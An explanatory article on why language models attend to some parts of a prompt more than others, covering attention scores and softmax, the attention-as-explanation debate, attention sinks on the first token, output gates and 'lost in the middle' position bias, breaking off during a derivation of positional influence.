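# Why language models attend to some parts of a prompt more than others: what interpretability can and cannot explain

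## How a transformer allocates attention, and what an explanation would have to show

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by letting each part draw information from other parts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models descend from it. These models generate text by predicting what comes next, appending the prediction and repeating. At each step, the model computes attention weights, which are numbers that determine how much it draws from each earlier piece of the text. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can print these weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, have had much less success explaining why the weights have the values they do.

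### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

Models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The splits can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it opens a paragraph.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and tens of thousands in some large models. This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, a vector at that position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since, and it does no processing of its own.

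A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also known as MLP layers. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and only attention layers move information between positions. If the answer at the end of a prompt depends on a name four pages earlier, then attention carried information about that name forward, perhaps in several steps.

Each attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel, eight in the original design. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. At the current position it needs the query. At every position it may draw on, it needs the key, which it will compare with the query, and the value, which holds the material that will move. For current position i and earlier position j, the attention score is

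sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where q is the query, k the key and d the number of entries in each. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way and are long. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of longer vectors spread over a wider range: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance d. With the original 64 entries per head, typical scores would otherwise run to 8 or so in either direction, and the next step reacts badly to large numbers.

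That next step is the softmax, which converts scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over every position m the head can attend to, so the weights for each query add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and uses a final matrix to write the total to the residual stream at the current position.

The scores also depend on the causal mask and position encoding. A model that predicts the next token must not see it first, so the attention layer sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Position encoding is needed because the dot product between two token vectors is the same wherever the tokens are, so without extra information the model could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to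 each token vector, chosen so that a shift by a fixed number of positions is always the same linear operation. A head can use this to attend to the previous token, for example. Later methods such as rotary encoding represent relative position explicitly. With either method, a score depends on both the tokens' content and their positions, and you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

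### Softmax as a competition

Suppose a head may draw on three positions. The table gives the weights for three sets of scores.

| Scores | Weights |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

Only the third score changed between the top row and the middle one. The weight on the first position fell from 0.67 to 0.42, even though neither that position nor its match with the query had changed. The bottom row adds 5 to every score and leaves the weights as they were, because the common factor exp(5) cancels from the numerator and denominator. The ratio of the first weight to the second is the same in all three rows. Their scores differ by 1, so the ratio is e, about 2.7.

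The number of tokens also affects how much weight each one gets. A token whose score is 5 above all the others gets about 60 per cent of the weight if there are 100 other tokens and about 13 per cent if there are 1,000. Padding a prompt with low-scoring tokens can therefore reduce the weight on the one sentence that matters.

Nobody can explain an attention weight by looking only at the token that received it. A property of the query that raises the score equally at every position has no effect on the weights, however large the increase. An explanation has to name something that raised the score at this position and was weaker or missing at the others. It also has to compare scores within one query because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, scores from different queries are not on a common scale and there is no clearly right way to put them on one.

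### Two circuits in one head

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the attention head in a form that most later work has adopted. The query and key matrices always appear multiplied together, as do the value and output matrices, so a head can be split into two parts. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from the attended position and writes to the current one.

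"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes an error in small models that results from the split between the QK and OV circuits. One head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit made both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit, given "keep", raised the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to which word is attending to "keep", the head also promoted "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

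In the simplest transformer, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, a table with one entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary completely accounts for each attention score. For a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, because the algorithm is no longer a mystery but nobody can hold all the contents in their head.

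From the second layer on, there is no such table, because queries and keys depend on everything in the residual stream at a position, including what earlier heads have moved there from other positions. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. An earlier head has written into the stream at the first "Curie" that the previous token was "Marie". The induction head's QK circuit matches the second "Marie" with that information and attends to "Curie", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "Curie" as the next word. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), preliminary notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah describes the match as one between a feature X on the query side and a feature "the previous token was X" on the key side.

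A feature in this sense is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something a person can name. Activations are the internal numbers that a network computes on a given input, including the residual stream. The individual numbers in a vector rarely have such a meaning. The usual explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which works tolerably well if only a few are active at a time. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A person then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and labels it.

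Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at more than a dozen institutions, reports that when some of GPT-4's activations were replaced with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The review also notes that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Still, a person can check a claim like "this head matched a name against an earlier record of the same name", and researchers currently rely mainly on features to make such claims.

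### Four questions about one weight

Someone who points at a bright square in an attention plot and asks for an explanation may be asking any of these:

- Where did the weight go?
- Why was the score high there, compared with the scores elsewhere?
- What did the head copy from that position?
- Did the copying change the model's output?

A head can attend strongly to a position that has little effect on the model's output. If the position's value vector is close to zero, even an attention weight of 0.9 moves almost nothing from it. A head may also copy a lot of information that later layers never use, or that another head supplies anyway. Researchers learned to distinguish what an attention plot shows from what affects the output through a dispute that began in 2019, over models that were not transformers.

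*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state after each word. A single attention layer on top took a weighted average of those states. It had become common to highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this practice in two ways.

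They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word (its gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts to be sorted into hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word on its own, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the recurrent states caused the low correlations, since the state at any word may contain information about all the other words.

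Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the model put its weight on "waste", as a human reader might. They constructed another set of weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the original weights at random shifted the prediction by a median of 0.006. Across their datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different from the originals as mathematically possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

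Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the inference from the substituted weights. They argued that a trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, and that Jain and Wallace had cut that link and then searched for new weights separately for every text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one number. With that much freedom, it would be surprising not to find alternative weights, and the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

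They ran four tests of their own. In the first, making all the attention weights equal hardly hurt performance on several of the datasets. On one news task, the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does not need attention for a task, changing its attention weights cannot show whether they explain its predictions. They then retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without tampering. On the diabetes data, they varied a lot for patients without the disease. Next, they put the trained model's attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the trained model's weights, so those weights did carry information about which words mattered.

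In their last test, the fairest version of the original challenge, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, the second model matched the first one's accuracy with clearly different weights, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the simpler network weights from a model trained this way, its score on film reviews dropped from 0.905 to 0.700. Such weights worked as well as the originals on only one of the four datasets, which was about anaemia.

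Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, which reflects what the model actually computed. They conceded that their results should give pause to anyone who hopes to read the one faithful explanation off the weights. The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Trained weights contain real information about which words are useful, but we still can't tell from a weight whether the prediction depended on it. Seven years later, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, a 2026 overview, still lists attention as mechanism versus attention as explanation among the active research questions.

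Transformers make the problem worse because the residual stream, like a recurrent state, may mix information from different tokens, and dozens of layers give it more opportunity to do so. When a head in a late layer attends to the position of "Curie", it may be fetching information that an earlier head left there and that has little to do with the word. But the problem is also easier to study in transformers, because researchers now routinely test heads with causal interventions, in which they change or remove an internal quantity and see whether the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats plots of attention weights as correlational evidence that is good for suggesting hypotheses, and calls for an intervention before making causal claims.

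An experiment meant to test one attention head can end up testing a group of them, because in many recent models several heads share one set of keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which compared the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families, found that removing one shared set disrupts every head that depends on it.

### Why the score is the open part

The attention weights show where the attention went, and interventions can show whether it mattered. SAEs and related tools can reveal at least part of what a head copied. None of these methods explains why the score was high, which is the remaining question.

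*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) instead treats the OV circuit as the opaque half and calls the QK circuit "already legible", since anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it. That is fair if the aim is to know where a head attends. But Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the options to answer. A plot shows that the model attended to B, but not the reasoning that singled out B, which took place as the attention score was formed.

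Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that the "core remaining problem" was understanding why models attend where they do. They had spent about a year on attention and had made progress on other parts of it. One of their tools learned 100,000 features for a layer of an 18-layer model, each recording where information came from, where it went and what it was. Many were easy to interpret. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. But the tool took the original model's attention weights as given, so it could not show, even in principle, how those weights arose. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the output of attention layers have the same limitation.

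The arithmetic of the score is part of the trouble. A query reflects everything in the residual stream at one position and a key reflects everything at another, and the dot product multiplies each ingredient of the one with each ingredient of the other. If 50 features are active on either side, the score is a sum of 2,500 products, some positive and some negative. A list of the features present at both positions does not say which pairs made the difference, and because of the softmax the same accounting has to cover the competing positions too. (Attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt, had the same gap until researchers extended them to scores.)

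Sharkey and colleagues had described the obstacles a few months earlier, in January 2025. Attention heads, they argue, are no better than single neurons as units for taking a network apart, since one head can carry out several unrelated behaviours. They also warn, citing Jain and Wallace, that attention patterns are often misleading. One behaviour may also be spread over several heads, which is known as attention superposition, and they find no obvious way to apply SAE-type methods to something distributed like that. Their more general complaint is that these methods describe the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism but not the mechanism itself, which for attention is the QK circuit.

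Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain a head's attention pattern by training one encoder on its queries and another on its keys. They let each query feature interact with only one key feature, its partner. Each pair contributed a share of the attention score, and together the shares were supposed to reproduce the pattern. In the simplest version, where each partner supplies a single number, the pairs could not match the pattern well without using a great many features at once. About a thousand induction features, some of them quite specific (one set dealt with surnames, another with syllables in words that begin with C or K), made nearly all of the contribution, however many other features the researchers added. The team presented these results as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting. It suspected that single-number pairs may be too limited to describe how attention forms,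 and it moved on to richer ones.

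## The first token: why it draws attention whatever it says

The first token of a prompt often receives more attention than all the others together. In many models, this token is a meaningless marker that the software adds to the start of every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, almost 80 per cent of the attention on a typical prompt goes to this marker. A token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. Researchers have traced how models produce this pattern almost matrix by matrix, but they still disagree about its purpose.

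### When the first tokens leave the cache

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" while trying to make long conversations use less memory and computation. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, and this cache grows with the text. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the latest tokens, say 1,024, and delete the oldest entry whenever a new one arrives. One would expect the model to lose the start of the conversation but otherwise work as before.

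The model's predictions broke down as soon as the first tokens left the cache. Xiao and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

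Deleting a book's first four tokens from the cache can badly damage a model's predictions 60,000 tokens later, though the words themselves can hardly matter that much. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those tokens with newlines, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content made little difference. Because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, deleting a first token that holds 80 per cent of the weight multiplies every other weight by five, and the head writes something quite different to the residual stream. The effect varies between models. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, losing the first four raised the perplexity of MPT-7B from 15 to 460, but that of Falcon-7B only from 12 to 18.

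The remedy was to always keep the first four tokens in the cache. Several models then remained stable over 4 million tokens of text, though they could still use only what was in the cache. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts had no consistent opening token. To test this, they trained small models, and one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text needed only that token kept permanently.

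### From the causal mask to a constant key

The newline test shows that position matters, but not how a position gets a high score. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation through Llama and Qwen models.

It begins with the causal mask, which leaves the first token only itself to attend to. Softmax over a single score gives a weight of exactly 1, whatever the query and key are. Every head therefore copies the token's own value in full, and the whole attention layer reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

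output₁ = h₁ · Σ W_V W_O

Here h₁ is the input at the first position, W_V and W_O are a head's value and output matrices, and the sum runs over the heads. At the first position, the same matrix applies in every prompt, whereas the output at any later position depends on the preceding text. In these models, this matrix turns almost any token towards the same direction.

An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever points in that direction. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second layer. For a handful of the vector's entries, Sun and colleagues approximate the block's output as

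outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where s is the trigger direction, h is the input and λₖ is the gain for entry k. Because of the square, a token with twice as much of s in it gets four times the output. The gains are enormous for these few entries and all of them share nearly the same s, so they jump together and in nearly fixed proportions. The resulting values, known as massive activations, can be thousands of times larger than ordinary ones. Later layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations dominate the residual stream until one or a few blocks near the end add the same values with the opposite sign.

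To see how general this was, Sun and colleagues put every item in the vocabulary at the first position. In seven models, 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of them developed massive activations there but rarely did elsewhere. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

Before each attention layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector at every position to a standard length. For example, two different first tokens might have the vectors (2000, 1000, 3, −2) and (2000, 1000, −5, 4), shortened here to four entries. Rescaled to length 2, both become (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) to two decimal places. Only the last two entries differed between the tokens, and normalisation shrinks them almost to zero. Each head computes its key from the rescaled vector, so the key is nearly the same whichever token comes first.

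Whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the sink gets a higher score by default. With a score 5 above 100 ordinary tokens, the sink gets about 60 per cent of the weight, as in the earlier example. If one of those tokens now matches the query and scores 8 above the rest, that token gets 92 per cent of the weight and the sink's share falls below 5 per cent.

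Full stops and newlines can become sinks in nearly the same way. Their starting vectors happen to line up with a learned scaling inside the normalisation step, which makes them unusually long after it. In the early layers, several heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself, whatever came before. Attention therefore acts on the token as an almost fixed matrix, much as it does on the first token, and the feed-forward block completes its change into a sink.

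### How far the mechanism holds

Other groups have found the same sequence in other models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B. Massive activations appeared at a single layer, the first token's state hardly varied between inputs from then on, and sinks began in the next layer. Qwen3-4B has no marker at the beginning of a text, so this consistency cannot come from the first token always being the same. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the first token's vector jumps at the same layer where the sink emerges.

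The two appear together, but that does not prove that one causes the other. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) tested for causation by editing the residual stream after a layer had computed its attention. This left that layer's attention weights unchanged but changed the sinks in later layers. In Qwen2.5, the edit reduced the next layer's preference for the first position. However, the edited property does not fully determine the sink, and later layers can weaken or redirect the effect.

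The amplifier is the most disputed step. The formula above assumes that the block's activation function, a curve applied to each number, leaves the numbers for these tokens almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models. They traced the trigger to a single entry of the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B it is entry 894, which was 8.8 for the first token in their example, while every other entry was below 2. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest number into entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into entry 0 or 1742 did not. In their analysis, the output also grows with the square of the input, so the disagreement is about what triggers the amplifier.

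Older models can work differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to three things: a constant that the model adds to its queries, how the first feed-forward layer processes the position encoding, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. The authors conclude that no single mechanism produces sinks everywhere.

Sun and colleagues came to a similar view by training models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Each model differed from the standard design in one respect. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that put a large average weight on the sink.

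| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each number | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Fixed gate on each output channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Input-dependent gate on each output channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
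| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Either change to the normalisation largely eliminated massive activations but left the sinks in place. Leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss made massive activations grow tenfold and removed most of the sinks. So neither requires the other, although they usually occur together in standard models. The model with the bounded function still used its first token as a fixed reference point. It did this through what Sun and colleagues describe only as "alternative strategies", and nobody has a comparable step-by-step account of how those work.

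The sink ratio was also lower with smaller heads, falling from 46.0 per cent with the standard 128 dimensions per query and key to 4.1 per cent with 8. This fits the geometric explanation, since a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

### What the sink is for

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to softmax, which makes each token's attention weights sum to one. When no earlier token is a good match, the weight still has to go somewhere, and training easily settles on the first token because every later token can attend to it. The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, may favour early tokens in other ways too. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps and let tokens attend in both directions, also use softmax and have sinks, but their sinks move from step to step. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion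 Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that masking the strongest of these sinks does little harm to performance. It therefore seems that softmax creates the need for a sink and the causal mask fixes its position at the beginning.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested the idea of surplus attention by changing the training task for tiny models of about a million parameters. A model trained to predict every token put 31.6 per cent of its attention on the first one. A model trained only on the final answer put 4.9 per cent there and was about as accurate. The researchers concluded that sinks arise because a model must produce an output at many positions where there is nothing useful to attend to. But the second model also received far less training signal, which could itself have weakened the sink. Sun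 and colleagues found weaker sinks in poorly trained models, with the sink ratio falling to 18.6 per cent at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

Barbero and colleagues argue that it can be useful for a head to do nothing because attention layers mix information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour is left. A head can avoid this mixing by attending to a token with a very small value vector.

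For example, one head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning. In the example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly any when it attends to the marker.

To test the claim about mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma, "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at the other positions changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This shows that Gemma relies on the marker to limit mixing. But a model that learned to use a marker might go wrong without it for several reasons, and the test can't show why training produced the sink.

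The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions, including strong sinks in about 80 per cent of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. Sun and colleagues' results fit the length prediction poorly. Increasing the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio only from 42.1 to 46.0 per cent, and training on late positions alone, where there is most to mix, removed most sinks. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks mainly help heads with short-range prediction by reducing the influence of distant tokens.

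Shi and colleagues attribute the sink to the first token's collapsed representation. They argue that because this token's state is nearly the same in every prompt, attention patterns become too similar across prompts. When they weakened the effect by masking some entries of the input to attention, the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B rose from 53.8 to 54.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 86.7 to 87.5 per cent on a set of science questions. These gains are small, and Shi and colleagues advise against removing sinks entirely because the model appears to use them. Their explanation fits standard models, but not the models Sun and colleagues trained that had sinks and almost no massive activations.

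A sink may also carry something useful. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, looked for evidence of this in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They started with the value vectors, because a head that puts 90 per cent of its weight on one position can have zero output only if the value vector there is at most a ninth as long as the longest one. In the image model DINOv2-G, many sinks in the early and middle layers had very short value vectors. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every position. The two groups look alike on an attention plot, but setting the first group's value vectors to zero made little difference, whereas removing the second group's contribution changed the model's final representations.

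This result does not apply directly to the first token of a language model. An image patch can attend to the whole image and gather information before passing it on. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it can pass the same constant to every later position but no information about the rest of the prompt.

### Gates that let a head emit nothing

If a sink is a head's way of doing nothing, another way of doing nothing should make it unnecessary. An output gate provides one by multiplying what the head has gathered by a number between 0 and 1:

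outputᵢ = gᵢ · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The model computes gᵢ from its state at the current position. With gᵢ near 0, the head writes almost nothing, wherever its attention went.

In the best-known result, quoted by Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent in a model of 15 billion parameters. The average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect in their own models, with no loss in perplexity. A fixed gate left the sink ratio at 42.2 per cent. A gate that depended only on which token stood at the position left it at 31.1 per cent, and a single gate shared by all heads left it at almost the same level. To replace the sink, then, the gate has to be computed separately for each head and depend on the context.

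This is good evidence that sinks work as a switch. But a closed gate also stops a head from mixing information, so we can't tell from this result whether sinks let a head do nothing in general or prevent over-mixing in particular. The result counts against the stronger claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. On RULER, a test of long-context performance, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, while the ungated one scored 31.7.

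In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gates eliminated the do-nothing sinks but increased the number of sinks that broadcast a shared update. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) says it is still unclear how gates suppress sinks.

We don't yet know whether the remedy works at very long contexts. Rizwan and colleagues set out to test this on Kimi K3, an open model with a context window of a million tokens that combines gates with a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers. So far they have published only a plan for that test, with criteria for success fixed in advance, and experiments on tiny models with at most 768 tokens. In those models, the gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, but ungated models that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent. The gates were also 69 per cent open on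 average, compared with 12 per cent in the model of Qiu and colleagues, so they had barely learned to close. Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive.

### Giving the first token something to say

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, gave the first token information about the rest of the prompt. While the model was reading the prompt, they lifted the causal mask for that token at one layer, so that it could attend to everything after it. Without retraining, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B rose modestly, from 77.3 per cent with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 78.6 per cent, averaged over four tests with images and text. The sink also weakened, and more attention went to tokens with content.

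In an unmodified Llama or Qwen model, the first token has no such information. Its high score comes from a mask, a fixed matrix, an amplifier and a normalisation step, and the user's words have almost no effect on any of them. A weight of 80 per cent on the first token therefore doesn't show what was important in the prompt, even when every step that produced the weight is known. The prompt matters because the first token keeps its weight only while no other token scores higher, and explaining why another token does requires looking at what the query and that token's key contain.

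## The middle of a long prompt: why the beginning and the end count for more

Moving a passage to a different place in a prompt can change whether a language model uses it. Researchers call this position bias. Its best-known form is the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models do better when the fact they need is near the beginning or end of a long prompt than when it is halfway through. Part of this pattern follows mathematically from the causal mask and the residual stream, so it is present before training. But models with the same basic design differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose, and a single model can lose nearly all or none of its accuracy depending on the surrounding text.

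### Twenty documents and one answer

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages followed by one question. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant, so they were easy to confuse with the right one. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage in the list.

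Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve: it was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 per cent of the questions when it received only that passage, and 56.1 per cent when it received no passages and had to rely on memory. Moving the passage could lower its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages, it did worse than with no passages at all.

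A second task required no understanding of language. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle. When Liu and colleagues put the request before the list as well as after it, models became nearly perfect at this task. The causal mask may explain the improvement. If the request comes only at the end, no entry in the list can attend to it, so their keys contain no information about which entry was requested. However, stating the question twice hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages, so the causal mask can't fully explain why models do worse in the middle.

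Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, showed the U shape too. Encoder-decoder models, whose encoders let tokens attend in both directions, were much less sensitive to position, though only on prompts no longer than those they were trained on. This difference was an early hint that the causal mask contributes to the U shape.

### How much position still matters

The U shape is not universal. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long prompts, extended the measurements to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly favoured text near the end of the prompt, and in long prompts they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

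*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test on newer models, with 500 questions per language and the answer in one of five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, with reasoning modes switched off.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
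| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most models still had a faint U shape, and reasoning before answering flattened it further. A gap of 2 points is only about ten questions, so some of the remaining difference may be chance. But Li and colleagues chose the other 19 passages at random, which makes the test easier than the original. The pattern was different on multiple-choice questions, where models usually did best when the correct answer was the first option.

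Accuracy in the middle of the prompt drops again when the distractors are harder. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition. When the other text was maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 per cent of the problems at the end of the longest prompts and 8 per cent of those in the middle. Three of the four newest models scored within 6 percentage points of their end-of-prompt accuracy when the problem was in the middle. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, even though three of them reasoned before answering.

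Among the five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 per cent when it was at the end. The models had apparently solved the wrong problem. This is partly a failure to tell which of the prompt's many unanswered questions to answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate that failure from sensitivity to position.

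These results make it hard to give one figure for position bias. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the effect varies with model, prompt length and task. It also cites evidence that the effect is marginal in practical search systems, where position affects the distracting passages as well as the relevant one.

### Why early tokens gain influence with every layer

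*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a position bias in an untrained model. Influence here means how strongly the model's final state at the last position responds to a small change in an earlier token. In an untrained model, queries and keys are random, so the attention scores are close to zero and softmax gives every available token about the same weight. The derivation leaves out feed-forward layers, because they move no information between positions, and at first it also leaves out residual connections.

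If each position in a three-token prompt attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, the third position holds an equal mixture of all three tokens after one layer. In the second layer, it averages the first layer's outputs at all three positions. The first token makes up all of the first output, half of the second and a third of the last, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61. The second token's share is 0.28 and the third's is 0.11. No attention weight favoured the first token, but it has over five times the influence of the third because more routes lead from it to the final position.

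For a long prompt, let x be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and scale influence so that it averages 1 over the prompt. After one layer, the influence is 1 everywhere. In the second layer, the last position also receives the token through every position y between x and the end. Position y averages over a stretch of length y, so it passes on the token with weight 1/y, and the total is

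∫ₓ¹ (1/y) dy = ln(1/x)

Each further layer adds another integral of this kind. If H layers give a power of the logarithm, the next layer gives

∫ₓ¹ (1/z) · (ln(z/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)! dz

Substituting u = ln(z/x) turns this into the integral of u^(H−1) / (H−1)! from 0 to ln(1/x), which is (ln(1/x))^H / H!. So after H layers the influence is

ρ_H(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

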